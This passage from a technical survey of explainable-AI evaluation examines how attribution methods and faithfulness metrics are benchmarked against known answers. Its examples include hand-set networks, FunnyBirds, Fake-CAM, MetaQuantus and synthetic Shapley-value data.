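A second AttributionLab network counts white pixels and returns the remainder after division by 30. The reference answer assigns 1 to every white pixel. For an image with 100 white pixels, the output is 10, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline assigns 0.1 to each white pixel, which Zhang and colleagues rescale to 1. For an image with 90 white pixels, the output is 0, the same as for a black image, so Integrated Gradients assigns 0 to every pixel, even though removing one white pixel would raise the output to 29. Zero is correct as a pixel's contribution relative to a black image, but the reference value of 1 is also a reasonable way to mark the pixel as relevant.

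### Unit tests for attribution methods

Programmers use unit tests to check one small piece of a program's behaviour at a time. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, apply the idea to attribution methods. For tables of numbers, they pair artificial data with small hand-set networks, each of which does one thing:

- A weighted sum adds up the features, each multiplied by a fixed weight.
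- In the conflict test, one feature cancels another, much as a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature less reassuring.
- In the interaction test, one feature sets the weight of another. For example, salary might count for more in a credit score if the client is old.
- In the test of pertinent negatives, a value of zero is itself informative, as with a heart rate of zero.
- In the uncertainty test, some features add the same amount to the score of every class, so they have no effect on the probabilities.

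Other tests cover logical rules and sudden changes in the gradient. All the methods did well on the weighted sum, but their results differed on the other tests. On a network that computes a logical AND, KernelSHAP had a mean squared error of 0.355, compared with 0.010 for another way of sampling Shapley values. Both methods estimate the same kind of quantity, so most of the gap probably comes from how well they estimate it.

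The uncertainty test exposed a discrepancy in DeepLIFT as implemented in Captum, a widely used software library of attribution methods. DeepLIFT passes the output's difference from a baseline back through the network layer by layer. Features that have no effect should score zero, and they did under all the other methods, but DeepLIFT's average squared score for them was 62.9.

Lee and colleagues traced this error to a normalisation step. DeepLIFT's inventors recommend explaining the class scores before the softmax and normalising the attributions. Captum normalises them only when the user explains the probabilities. Explaining the class scores reduced the error to 0.991, and adding the missing normalisation reduced it to zero.

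Without the hand-set network, the problem would have gone unnoticed, because DeepLIFT's error on trained networks in the same test was only 0.002.

### Known weights still need a rule

Lee and colleagues define most of their references by setting features to zero and recording how the output changes. If two features interact, the result depends on which one they set to zero first. Suppose an old client has a salary of 2, and the model multiplies salary by 1 for young clients and by 3 for old ones. Salary and age together then contribute $3 \times 2 = 6$.

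| Rule | Salary | Age group |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the salary first, then the age group | 6 | 0 |
| Remove the age group first, then the salary | 2 | 4 |
| Average over both orders (Shapley value) | 4 | 2 |

The interaction test uses the first rule, which assigns zero to the age group even though changing the client from old to young would lower the output by 4. Exact Shapley values would therefore count as wrong. On the hand-set network, Shapley value sampling had an error of 0.073, while Integrated Gradients had none. The conflict test removes the features in the opposite order, so a method could match one test's rule perfectly and still fail to match the other's.

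The rule also defeats the purpose of the test of pertinent negatives. Lee and colleagues want a heart rate of zero to get a non-zero score, because it shows that the heart has stopped. But their formula compares the model's output before and after setting the feature to zero. A feature that is already zero doesn't change, so its reference score is zero. Integrated Gradients and both Shapley methods matched this reference perfectly.

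*Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* (Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev, 2023) also sets weights by hand, for an image network that detects small patterns and classifies images by logical combinations of them. If a class requires two patterns, the reference answer gives full influence to both. If either pattern is enough and both are present, it divides the influence between them. XAI-Units instead divides the credit equally in both cases, as the Shapley value does for the minimum and the maximum.

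Neither rule is a mistake, and inspecting the weights could not settle which is right. Brandt and colleagues found cases where even their own rule gave no clear answer, such as when a class requires the absence of a pattern that can take more than one form. They left those cases out of their test images.

Within their rule, they found that Guided Backprop and SmoothGrad both located pixels that raised the output with a precision of about 0.7, but pixels that lowered it with a precision below 0.5. In August 2026, Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027) presented a successor, *BEAM*, which adds hand-set transformers. They report that attribution methods highlight every copy of a pattern even when only some copies affect the output, and don't show when an image belongs to a class because something is missing.

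### Whether hand-set networks resemble trained ones

A failure on a hand-set network proves that a method can fail, but users of attribution methods want to know whether it works on trained networks. The colour counter is built from standard parts but behaves unusually, because its orange detector responds to only one exact shade. Along a straight line from dark grey to that orange, the detector's gradient is zero until the colour is within one unit of the target. Trained networks usually respond more gradually, so gradient-based methods may work better on them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network does not fully resemble a trained one.

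Lee and colleagues could check this directly, because they also trained an ordinary network on the data for each test. The table gives the mean squared errors for two of the tests.

| Test | Network | Integrated Gradients | Shapley value sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Hand-set | 0.175 | **0.055** |
| | Trained | **0.060** | 0.068 |
| Interaction | Hand-set | **0.000** | 0.073 |
| | Trained | 0.084 | **0.074** |

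In each test, one method clearly led on the hand-set network, but on the trained network the differences were small and well within the variation between runs. Lee and colleagues suggest why the lead disappeared in the conflict test. In the hand-set network, the cancelling feature pushes a hidden unit to zero, where its gradient is also zero, so Integrated Gradients gives neither feature any credit. A trained network probably spreads the conflict over many units, some of which still pass on a signal.

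The trained networks in this comparison were not perfectly accurate and may not have learned the intended rule, so some of their error may come from the reference. The table is still a good reason not to choose an attribution method for a trained network by its rank on a hand-set one. Hand-set networks are more useful for finding faults in attribution methods, as with DeepLIFT.

Models that follow written rules are even further from trained networks. In 2021, Riccardo Guidotti proposed generating artificial classifiers whose reasoning is known in advance, so that each prediction comes with a reference explanation. The teex software library includes this method, and its guide, *Generating data with available g.t. feature importance explanations*, describes it as a way to generate transparent classifiers. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who include Guidotti, point out that rule-based classifiers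 can test only attribution methods that work from inputs and outputs, not those that need a network's internal layers, such as Grad-CAM.

### Birds with removable parts

Training a network avoids the doubts about hand-set weights, but then nobody can read the reference answer from the weights. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, measure it instead. They rendered pictures of cartoon birds with five removable parts: beak (4 variants), eyes (3), feet (4), tail (9) and wings (6). These variants combine into 2,592 possible birds. They drew 50 at random to serve as species and trained networks to tell them apart.

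To measure a part's importance, they render the same scene without it and record how far the network's score for the species falls:

$$g_i = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_i)$$

Here $f$ is the score before the softmax, and $x \setminus S_i$ is the picture without part $i$. The new picture shows whatever was behind the part, so it has no grey patch that could distort the network's score.

A bird without a beak would still be out-of-distribution if the network had been trained only on complete birds. Hesse and colleagues therefore removed a random number of parts, from none to all five, in half the training images. If several species fitted what was left, they trained the network to treat those species as equally likely. This training also makes the network less likely to ignore a planted feature altogether, because it sometimes has to classify a bird from its tail alone.

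Like Hase and colleagues' training on texts with missing words, the benchmark has the drawback that it can't be applied to a network that has already been trained. A later score by the same group has the same drawback. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth train the network on images with one patch missing, then compute the score by deleting image patches instead of bird parts.

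To score an attribution, Hesse and colleagues add up its values within each part and compare the order of the five totals with the order of the five measured effects. They convert the rank correlation to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no correlation. Converting their results back gives these average correlations:

| Network | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | RISE | Input times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
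| VGG16 (convolutional) | 0.34 | **0.50** | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | **0.18** | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 0.30 | 0.40 | **0.58** | 0.02 |

RISE averages the network's outputs over many randomly masked copies of the image. A different method ranks first for each network, although all three networks classified at least 98% of complete birds correctly. Even the best correlation is modest. Hesse and colleagues suggest this may be because the methods fail to capture relative importance, or because one score per region is too simple a description of these networks.

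### Parts that can replace each other

The formula for $g_i$ measures how the network's output changes when one part is removed and the others stay. A network that recognises a species by its tail or its wings, whichever gives more evidence, behaves like the maximum of two inputs, so removing one part at a time gives both a score of zero.

FunnyBirds has a lot of this redundancy. For any species, $3 + 2 + 3 + 8 + 5 = 21$ of the other possible birds differ from it in exactly one part. With 50 species drawn at random from the 2,592 possible birds, the chance that none of those 21 is also a species is about 67%, so any four parts are enough to identify about two-thirds of the species. An ideal network would give such a species the same probability with any one part missing, so each of the five parts would get zero importance if importance were measured by the drop in probability. These zeros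 can't fully explain the prediction, because the network can only guess when all five parts are missing.

In practice, the reference isn't exactly zero, because Hesse and colleagues measure the score before the softmax, and that score can fall even when the species is not in doubt. But the order of the five parts may then depend on small changes in the network's confidence that don't change its answer. This may partly explain the low correlations.

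Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing one part at a time treats the network as if it processed each part separately. BagNet comes close to doing this because it adds up evidence from small patches, and it had the highest overall score in their comparison, 0.90. This result is consistent with the assumption having raised BagNet's score, but does not prove that it did.

FunnyBirds also has tests that remove several parts at once, but its tests can conflict. In the deletion check, removing every part that the explanation marks as important should change the prediction, so for the species whose tail and wings are each sufficient, an explanation has to mark both. The distractibility test penalises an explanation for marking any part whose removal, by itself, lowers the score by less than 5%, which here includes both the tail and the wings. Hesse and colleagues average the two kinds of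 test and set the threshold for "important" to balance them. This is a reasonable compromise, but it does not show which answer is correct.

### Silhouettes, time series and tables

In September 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the FunnyBirds approach to three other kinds of data.

Each silhouette is a white bird on a black background. Some of the original species differed only in colour, so the number of species fell from 50 to 47. Removing a part means turning its pixels black.

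For time series, they traced the outline of each silhouette and recorded the distance of every point from a fixed centre, which gives a sequence of up to 1,251 numbers. To remove a part, they erased it from the picture and traced the outline again. Removing a part that lies wholly inside the outline therefore has no effect. Removing a tail can also change the length of the outline, which shifts all the later points to new positions in the sequence. The fixed centre keeps the distances comparable but does not prevent this shift, so some of the measured effect may come from the shift rather than from the loss of the tail.

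For tables, they used three features, each with 101 levels from 0 to 1. The label is 1 if

$$0.5 \sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2} x_1\right) + 0.25 \sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2} x_2\right) + 0.125 \sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2} x_3\right) > 0.6$$

and 0 otherwise. To measure a feature's importance, they lower it by one level and record the change in the network's output. The altered inputs are clearly in-distribution, because there are only about 1.03 million possible inputs and the training set has about 4 million rows.

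The models had F1 scores of 0.89 for silhouettes, 0.63 for time series and 0.98 for tables. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that these differences don't affect the evaluation, because the reference describes what the model does, whether or not its predictions are correct. This is an advantage over planted features, which require an accurate model.

Their main measure, similarity, treats the attribution and the reference as two distributions and adds up the overlap. A perfect match scores 1.

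| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | **0.980** |
| Integrated Gradients | **0.380** | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | **0.380** | – | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | **0.522** | – |
| T-SHAP, a version of SHAP for time series (better variant) | – | 0.424 | – |
| LORE, which explains a prediction using artificial inputs near the original | – | – | 0.784 |

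The silhouette scores hardly separate the methods. The top three have standard deviations of about 0.43, so the scores vary far more between images than between methods. Another measure, based on whether important pixels rank above randomly chosen ones, reverses the order. LIME scores 0.932 and the gradient scores 0.500, the same as guessing. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME separates the bird from the background well but still fails to assign importance to the right parts.

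KernelSHAP probably scored very low on time series because it treated every point in the sequence as a separate feature, although neighbouring points belong to the same part of the bird.

### A reference that is nearly the gradient

The result that stands out is the gradient's 0.980 on tables. It looks like strong evidence for one of the simplest methods, but most of it follows from how Miró-Nicolau and colleagues defined importance. One level is a step of 0.01, so the reference for feature $i$ is

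$$g_i = f(x) - f(x - 0.01\,u_i) \approx 0.01\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i},$$

where $u_i$ is 1 for feature $i$ and 0 for the others. This is the standard way to approximate a gradient on a computer. The factor of 0.01 is the same for every feature, so it disappears when the similarity measure converts the scores into shares. The test therefore compares the gradient with an approximation of itself.

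Which method scores best depends on how much the reference changes each feature. For example, for the weighted sum in the rule for the label, at the input $(0.9, 0.5, 0.1)$, one reference could lower each feature by 0.01 and another could set it to 0.

| | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ | Share of $x_3$ | Similarity to the 0.01 reference | Similarity to the set-to-0 reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
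| Reference, lower by 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.32 | – | – |
| Reference, set to 0 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.03 | – | – |
| Gradient | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.33 | **0.99** | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients or SHAP, zero baseline | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.50 | **1.00** |

The sine curve is steep near 0 and almost flat near 1. The first feature therefore contributes most of the total, but lowering it slightly from 0.9 changes the output little. Both references describe the same function correctly. The gradient matches the small-step reference almost perfectly, while Integrated Gradients reaches only half the overlap. Integrated Gradients perfectly matches the reference that lowers the features all the way to 0, where the gradient reaches half the overlap.

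The trained network outputs a probability instead of this sum, so its numbers differ, but the same explanation applies. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP and LIME all used zero to represent an absent feature. Their attributions therefore covered the whole change from zero to the input, while the reference covered only the last hundredth of it. LORE, which came second, concentrates on inputs near the original, as the reference does.

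Miró-Nicolau and colleagues list the lack of an external baseline as an advantage of their reference. But lowering a feature by one level also compares the input with another input, and the choice of that other input affects the scores as much as a baseline would. This comparison suits someone who wants to know the effect of a slightly higher or lower value, but a patient asking why the network put their risk far above average needs a different one.

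When the reference answer comes from the network, a method isn't penalised for leaving out a feature the network never learned. But the reference matches the network only under the chosen definition of importance, so a method that follows another definition is penalised even when it computes its own scores perfectly. With three features, researchers could distinguish a different definition from a computation error with little computation. Three features have eight combinations of present and absent, so eight runs of the network would give exact Shapley values for an input, and KernelSHAP's distance from those values would measure its error in computing them.

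## Testing the evaluation metrics on cases with known answers

Nobody knows the correct attributions for a real photograph and an ordinary trained network, so researchers use metrics such as deletion curves instead. They can test a metric on a case where they know which attributions are right or wrong, and then rely on it for the photograph.

Domeniconi and colleagues tested evaluation metrics on their pasted shapes, treating each shape's outline as the correct map. They ran ten attribution methods on four networks and compared how well each metric's scores tracked the maps' similarity to the outlines. Their own composite metric, ARCC, did best. They then used ARCC on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, for which they had no correct maps, to argue that their new attribution method improves on existing ones.

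There are many metrics to test. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications that introduce or use automatic metrics for explanations, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. These groups cover seven qualities, including faithfulness, simplicity and stability.

When two metrics rank attribution methods differently, they may be poor measures of the same quantity, or they may measure different quantities. Making the metrics more accurate would bring them into agreement in the first case, but they could still disagree in the second.

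### A useless map with excellent scores

The simplest test case is a map known to be useless. In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) built one called Fake-CAM, which gives every pixel a score of 1 except the top-left, which gets 0. They compared it with real methods from the Grad-CAM family on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet.

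Two of their metrics multiply the image by the map and run the network on the result. Average Drop is the average percentage by which the network's confidence falls, and Average Increase is the percentage of images for which it rises. These are the results for one network, VGG-16:

| Map | Average Drop (lower is better) | Average Increase (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
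|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | **0.15** | **45.5** | 32.9 | 35.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.4 | 5.9 | 11.1 | 19.6 |
| Score-CAM | 26.1 | 24.8 | **9.5** | **47.0** |

Fake-CAM had the best Average Drop on all six networks in the study. Multiplying an image by its map blacks out only one corner pixel, so the network's confidence hardly changes. Confidence rises slightly nearly half the time, which explains the high Average Increase. Fake-CAM scored poorly on deletion but better than Grad-CAM on insertion, even though all but one of its pixels have the same value and were therefore restored in an arbitrary order.

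Average Drop measures whether the highlighted area is enough to keep the prediction, but it has no penalty for highlighting everything. Poppi and colleagues therefore combined it with two other scores in a metric called ADCC. Complexity is the share of the image that the map highlights, and coherency is high if the method returns the same map for the masked image. ADCC is the harmonic mean of coherency, 1 minus complexity and 1 minus Average Drop. Fake-CAM scored almost zero on it.

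A slightly different fake defeats ADCC too. Domeniconi and colleagues set every pixel to 0.5, apart from one at 0 and one at 1. This map has a complexity of about 0.5 and perfect coherency. If the network still recognises the dimmed image with full confidence, the score is

$$\text{ADCC} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{1} + \frac{1}{1 - 0.5} + \frac{1}{1 - 0}} = 0.75.$$

On VGG-16, Grad-CAM scored 0.54 and Score-CAM 0.82, so the fake method would fall between them. Domeniconi and colleagues found that its scores were indeed comparable to those of real methods, but that it scored low on ROAD, a test that fills removed pixels from their neighbours. ARCC is ADCC with ROAD in place of Average Drop.

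These findings have had a limited effect on practice. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) mentions Fake-CAM's near-perfect scores and calls for better metrics, but relies on ADCC and Average Increase for its main comparisons. The August 2026 review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* lists Average Drop among the metrics in current use.

### Checking whether a metric agrees with itself

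Researchers can check a metric's reliability, meaning whether it gives consistent results, without a known answer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) takes its checks from psychological testing, where several raters score the same set of tests. It treats each image as a rater and each attribution method as a test.

The experiment used one network, 10,000 small photographs, four attribution methods and an edge filter whose output does not depend on the network. Two metrics removed pixels in order of their scores, one starting with the highest and the other with the lowest. A third, faithfulness, was the correlation between each pixel's score and the effect of removing that pixel alone. Removed pixels were replaced with either the average colour or random colours.

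Krippendorff's alpha measures how consistently a metric ranks the methods from image to image. It is 1 if the ranking is always the same and 0 if it is random. Values below 0.65 usually count as unreliable, and the highest value in the study was 0.48. Without the edge filter, which was easier to rank consistently, the highest was 0.37.

A low alpha shows that the methods' average scores are a poor guide to which method to trust for the next image. It does not prove that the metric is at fault, because even a perfect metric would have an alpha near zero if one method really were better on half the images and another on the other half.

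The effect of replacement colour is clearer evidence of poor measurement. Tomsett and colleagues removed the same pixels in the same order, highest scores first, and replaced them with either the average colour or random colours. The correlation between the two sets of results was between 0.57 and 0.77, depending on the attribution method, and the choice of colour also changed which method ranked first. Few users have a reason to care about one replacement colour rather than the other, so this variation is mostly error.

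Reversing the order of removal also reversed the ranking of the methods. The edge filter was among the best when the lowest-scoring pixels were removed first. Its low scores fall on flat areas of colour, and filling these with the average colour removes little information. Input times gradient and SHAP did badly in this order, partly because their lowest scores are negative and can mark important pixels, as Cai and colleagues later found with ROAR. The two orders therefore measure partly different things. But removing the lowest scores first is also a poor test of faithfulness, because a filter that ignores the network does well on it.

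### Small changes and disruptive ones

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* introduces MetaQuantus, a more general reliability test. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) add noise to the input or to the network's weights, recompute the attributions, and apply the metric again. The metric's scores and its ranking of the attribution methods should stay about the same when the noise is too small to change the prediction, but the scores should get worse when the noise is strong enough to change it. The final result is the average of four measures of this behaviour, with 1 being a perfect result.

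On ImageNet, ten metrics scored between 0.48 and 0.70. The lowest was Faithfulness Correlation, which removes random sets of pixels and compares the fall in output with the total attribution of each set. When it ranked three attribution methods on individual images, only 33% to 34% of the methods kept their rank after a small change. Shuffling three items at random leaves a third of them in place on average, so the ranking was no more stable than chance. This is strong evidence of poor measurement, because the same metric produced both rankings. With Pixel flipping, 71% to 72% of the methods kept their rank.

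Hedström and colleagues stress that a reliable metric need not be valid, meaning it may not measure what it should. For example, another of their metrics is complexity, here the entropy of the map. The ranking of methods by complexity stayed the same after small changes, but complexity can be calculated without running the network, so it cannot show whether a map is faithful.

The test with strong noise is also questionable for metrics of faithfulness. A faithful attribution method should describe a damaged network as accurately as an intact one. In a linear model, for example, input times gradient gives each feature's exact contribution relative to zero, whatever the weights. An ideal metric would give it a perfect score both before and after the weights were scrambled, and MetaQuantus would penalise that metric because the score didn't change.

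### Real attributions against random scores

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, tried to test validity more directly. They define a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Here $u \succ v$ means that $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that $u$ scores higher than $v$ on the metric $F$. Since nobody knows which of two real attributions is more faithful, Chan and colleagues compared real attributions with random scores and assumed that the real ones were more faithful. They used three text datasets and two networks, BERT (a transformer) and a convolutional network (CNN), with 8,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and network.

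| Metric | What it checks | BERT | CNN | Average model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Output falls when the top words go | **76.7%** | **75.5%** | 5 |
| Sufficiency | Output holds when only the top words stay | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | Output rises as more important words return | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation | Scores match the effects of removing single words | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
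| Fraction to flip | Few words must go before the prediction changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Top-word flip | Removing the top word changes the prediction | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

With the last metric, most pairs tied because removing one word rarely changes the prediction. A tie counts as a failure, but the metric did not systematically favour random scores.

Even the best metric rated the random scores at least as highly as the real attribution in almost a quarter of the pairs. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency because they did well and need few model runs. However, it is uncertain which of the two is better. If the real attribution is more faithful than the random scores with a probability above $1 - \varepsilon$, the estimate of diagnosticity can be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 5\%$, the possible error exceeds the gap between the two metrics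 on both networks.

The test also favours metrics that resemble the attribution methods. Two of the methods that supplied the real attributions, LIME and word omission, work by removing words, as comprehensiveness does. In *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, Manna and Sett (2024) warn that such a metric may mainly measure how closely the method resembles the metric itself.

Distinguishing an attribution from random scores is also easier than choosing between two good attributions. On one sentence from a film review, fraction to flip ranked LIME first of four methods, while sufficiency ranked it last. Diagnosticity does not show which ranking was right. Shanklin and colleagues' four-feature model showed that even a perfect metric might not settle the question.

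*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) later extended diagnosticity to natural-language explanations, using edited language models. Chan and colleagues suggested moving to transparent models, which provide a faithful explanation directly.

### Decision trees as the known answer

In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) tested the metrics on decision trees. A tree makes its prediction by checking one pixel at a time, so anyone can list the pixels it used. They gave each of these pixels a score and the rest zero. They reasoned that these scores are a perfect explanation, so any metric that rates them as less than perfect must be wrong.

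They trained trees to predict a number calculated from how many circles, squares and crosses an image contained. Each of the two datasets had 52,000 images of 128 × 128 pixels, with 2,000 held back to test the metrics. One dataset had black backgrounds, so blacking out a shape usually produces an image like the others in the dataset. The other had textured backgrounds, where black patches look out of place.

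All four metrics gave the trees' explanations imperfect scores, and the best was 30% away from the expected value. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that current metrics are not reliable enough for real use.

That conclusion depends on their definition of a perfect explanation. They set the size of each score by impurity, a measure of how well a question separates the training examples, not by the pixel's effect on the current prediction. Suppose a tree checks pixel A first, and returns 1 if A is on and pixel B is off, and 5 otherwise. If both pixels are on, the path runs through both, so both get a positive score. Switching off B lowers the output to 1, but switching off A leaves it at 5. A metric that removes one pixel at a time would correctly find that A's score does not match its effect.

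The 30% could therefore come from poor measurement, from a difference in definition, or from both.

### The same metrics with and without unfamiliar inputs

AttributionLab isolates poor measurement more cleanly. Zhang and colleagues compared two versions of their hand-set colour counter, only one of which has an output that unfamiliar colours disturb. For each version, they ranked attribution methods by how well each matched the reference answer, then compared this ranking with those from three metrics: insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-N, which checks whether the total attribution of a set of pixels tracks the effect of removing them.

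| Metric | Rank correlation when the network ignores unfamiliar colours | Rank correlation when they disturb it |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

All three metrics became less accurate when unfamiliar colours disturbed the network, and insertion's ranking became almost unrelated to the correct one. Insertion was probably affected most because it starts from an image made entirely of replacement values. The metrics and the reference are defined the same way in both columns, so the difference between the columns is evidence of poor measurement. The correlations are imprecise because they cover only a few methods, but all three fell.

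Unfamiliar colours cannot explain why the correlations in the middle column are below 1. Some of the gap probably arises because the reference score depends on how much attribution falls on relevant pixels, while insertion and deletion use only the order of the pixels. A map that ranks every relevant pixel first but gives a little attribution to each of many background pixels would score well on insertion and badly against the reference.

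### From small models to large ones

Researchers who apply any of these results to real data have to assume that a metric behaves there as it did on the test case. Tomsett and colleagues report some evidence against this in a footnote. Before turning to reliability, they tried testing metrics on images generated by rules, using models simple enough that they knew the correct maps, but the results did not indicate what happened with more complex models and datasets. They give no numbers, so readers cannot tell how large the difference was.

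A metric could work on a decision tree and fail on a convolutional network, or the reverse. A decision tree reads single pixels scattered over the image, so covering a patch changes its output only if the patch contains one of them. A convolutional network responds to local patterns and can react to the edge of the patch itself. Lee and colleagues found a similar problem with attribution methods, which differed clearly on hand-set networks, but these differences mostly disappeared on trained ones.

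Domeniconi and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using the same four network designs for the shapes and for ImageNet, but they still rely on an assumption about the images. They deliberately included very small shapes, and ARCC gives higher scores to maps that highlight little of the image. This helps when the correct region is small, but it could lower the score of a faithful map for a network that recognises a beach from the whole scene. On the FunnyBirds images, ARCC's advantage over ROAD disappeared. Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that their shapes lack the variety of natural scenes.

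A more direct check would use a large network in which the answer is known. Researchers could stamp a BackX trigger on a photograph, confirm that it changes the prediction, and see whether a metric scores a map of the trigger better than a map of the object. Rawal and colleagues did something similar for tabular data with ten disguised models. Results from the photograph test would apply most directly to predictions that a trigger controls, and researchers would still have to test whether the metric works when the evidence is spread over an ordinary photograph.

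## Making synthetic data resemble real data

Many of the test cases so far contain one clear cue, such as a watermark, a tetromino or a coloured patch. Real data is messier. Simple benchmarks usually leave out several of its properties, and each could change which attribution method looks best:

- Real features are often correlated. A method that replaces features independently then runs the model on unrealistic combinations, while the gradient stays at the original input. A benchmark with independent features hides this weakness.
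- Many weak causes can act together. LIME usually limits how many features get a score, which helps when one watermark determines the class and hurts when hundreds of features each contribute a little.
- Labels contain noise. A network that partly fits the noise has small bumps in its output, and these affect the gradient at a single point. Methods that average over many points, such as SmoothGrad, could gain an advantage that clean labels would not reveal.
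- Evidence is often redundant. Occlusion and SHAP then give different scores, as with the maximum of two inputs, but with a single cue both methods look right.
- Real inputs can have hundreds or thousands of features, which makes Shapley values hard to estimate. Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, explained networks with 460 inputs. SHAP's scores still changed from run to run with 5,000 model evaluations per explanation, and became stable at 10,000.
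- Some concepts have no clear boundary in the input. Krell, Kamangir and colleagues (2023), in *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models*, studied a network that forecasts coastal fog. Its explanations depended heavily on how the researchers grouped the grid cells. A reference answer drawn at one scale would favour methods that work at that scale.

Researchers have built benchmarks that restore some of these properties while keeping a known answer.

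### Exact Shapley values from a known distribution

Observational Shapley values average the model's output over cases that match the known features, such as patients with the same age and glucose level. Computing them requires an average for every combination of features, but a real dataset rarely contains enough matching cases.

Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, avoid this problem by choosing the distribution themselves. Their software library, XAI-Bench, generates features from normal distributions, mixtures of these, or multinomial distributions. If the features are jointly normal with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the unknown features $U$ are also normal once we know the features $K$, with

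$$\mu_{U|K} = \mu_U + \Sigma_{UK}\Sigma_{KK}^{-1}(x_K - \mu_K), \qquad \Sigma_{U|K} = \Sigma_{UU} - \Sigma_{UK}\Sigma_{KK}^{-1}\Sigma_{KU}.$$

(The paper prints a plus sign in the second formula, which would mean that learning the values of some features makes the others less certain.) For a linear model, the average output follows directly from $\mu_{U|K}$. For a neural network, the library can draw as many samples as needed from the exact distribution, so the only error comes from sampling. The amount of computation still doubles with each added feature, and the 11 features of the wine data below already have 2,048 combinations.

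Observational Shapley values depend on the data as well as the model. Suppose $f(x_1, x_2) = x_2$, both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and the input is $(1, 1)$. The interventional Shapley values are $(0, 1)$ at any correlation. The observational ones are $(0.25, 0.75)$ at a correlation of 0.5 and $(0.495, 0.505)$ at 0.99, so $x_1$ gets almost half the total attribution even though the model doesn't use it.

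The choice of reference matters when interpreting XAI-Bench's results. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a neural network on features with a correlation of 0.5 and measured how closely each method's scores correlated with the exact Shapley values. SHAP scored 0.810 and SHAPR 0.930. SHAPR is a version of SHAP designed for dependent features, so it estimates the same quantity the test uses as its reference. XAI-Bench also offers the interventional version of this reference.

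### What happens as correlation rises

Liu and colleagues also raised the correlation between every pair of features from 0 to 0.99. They measured each method's faithfulness, which they define as the correlation between its scores and the change in output when each feature is replaced by a value predicted from the other features. With a linear rule and independent features, most methods had a faithfulness above 0.9. Faithfulness generally fell as the features became more correlated, and LIME's fell by up to about 90% at a correlation of 0.99. The faithfulness of MAPLE, which fits local linear models to similar training examples, stayed fairly stable under two of the nonlinear rules.

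Part of the fall may come from the metric. For example, suppose the model is $f = 2x_1 + x_2$, the features have a correlation of 0.99, and the input is $(1, 1.01)$. Relative to a baseline of zero, the features contribute 2 and 1.01. The metric replaces $x_1$ with its expected value given $x_2$, which is $0.99 \times 1.01 = 0.9999$, so the output changes by only 0.0002. It replaces $x_2$ with 0.99, which changes the output by 0.02. By this measure $x_2$ matters 100 times as much as $x_1$, although its weight is half as large. When features nearly determine one another, the metric depends mostly on the small differences between each feature's value and the value predicted from the other features, so even an attribution that perfectly reflects the model's weights can score badly.

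### A synthetic copy of a wine dataset

Liu and colleagues recommend that people with a particular application turn their own dataset into a synthetic one. They demonstrate this on a set of 4,898 wines, each with 11 measurements and a quality rating from 0 to 10:

1. Rescale every measurement to have mean 0 and variance 1, and compute the correlations.
2. Draw artificial wines from a normal distribution with those correlations.
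3. Give each artificial wine a rating using a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts from the ratings of the most similar real wines.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the synthetic copy and the original data, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones, averaged 0.20 for the measurements and was 0.23 for the ratings. The researchers also trained the same types of model on both datasets and explained the models' predictions for the same real wines. The mean squared difference between the two sets of explanations ranged from 0.009 to 0.052 for SHAP, LIME and MAPLE, compared with 1.988 for random scores.

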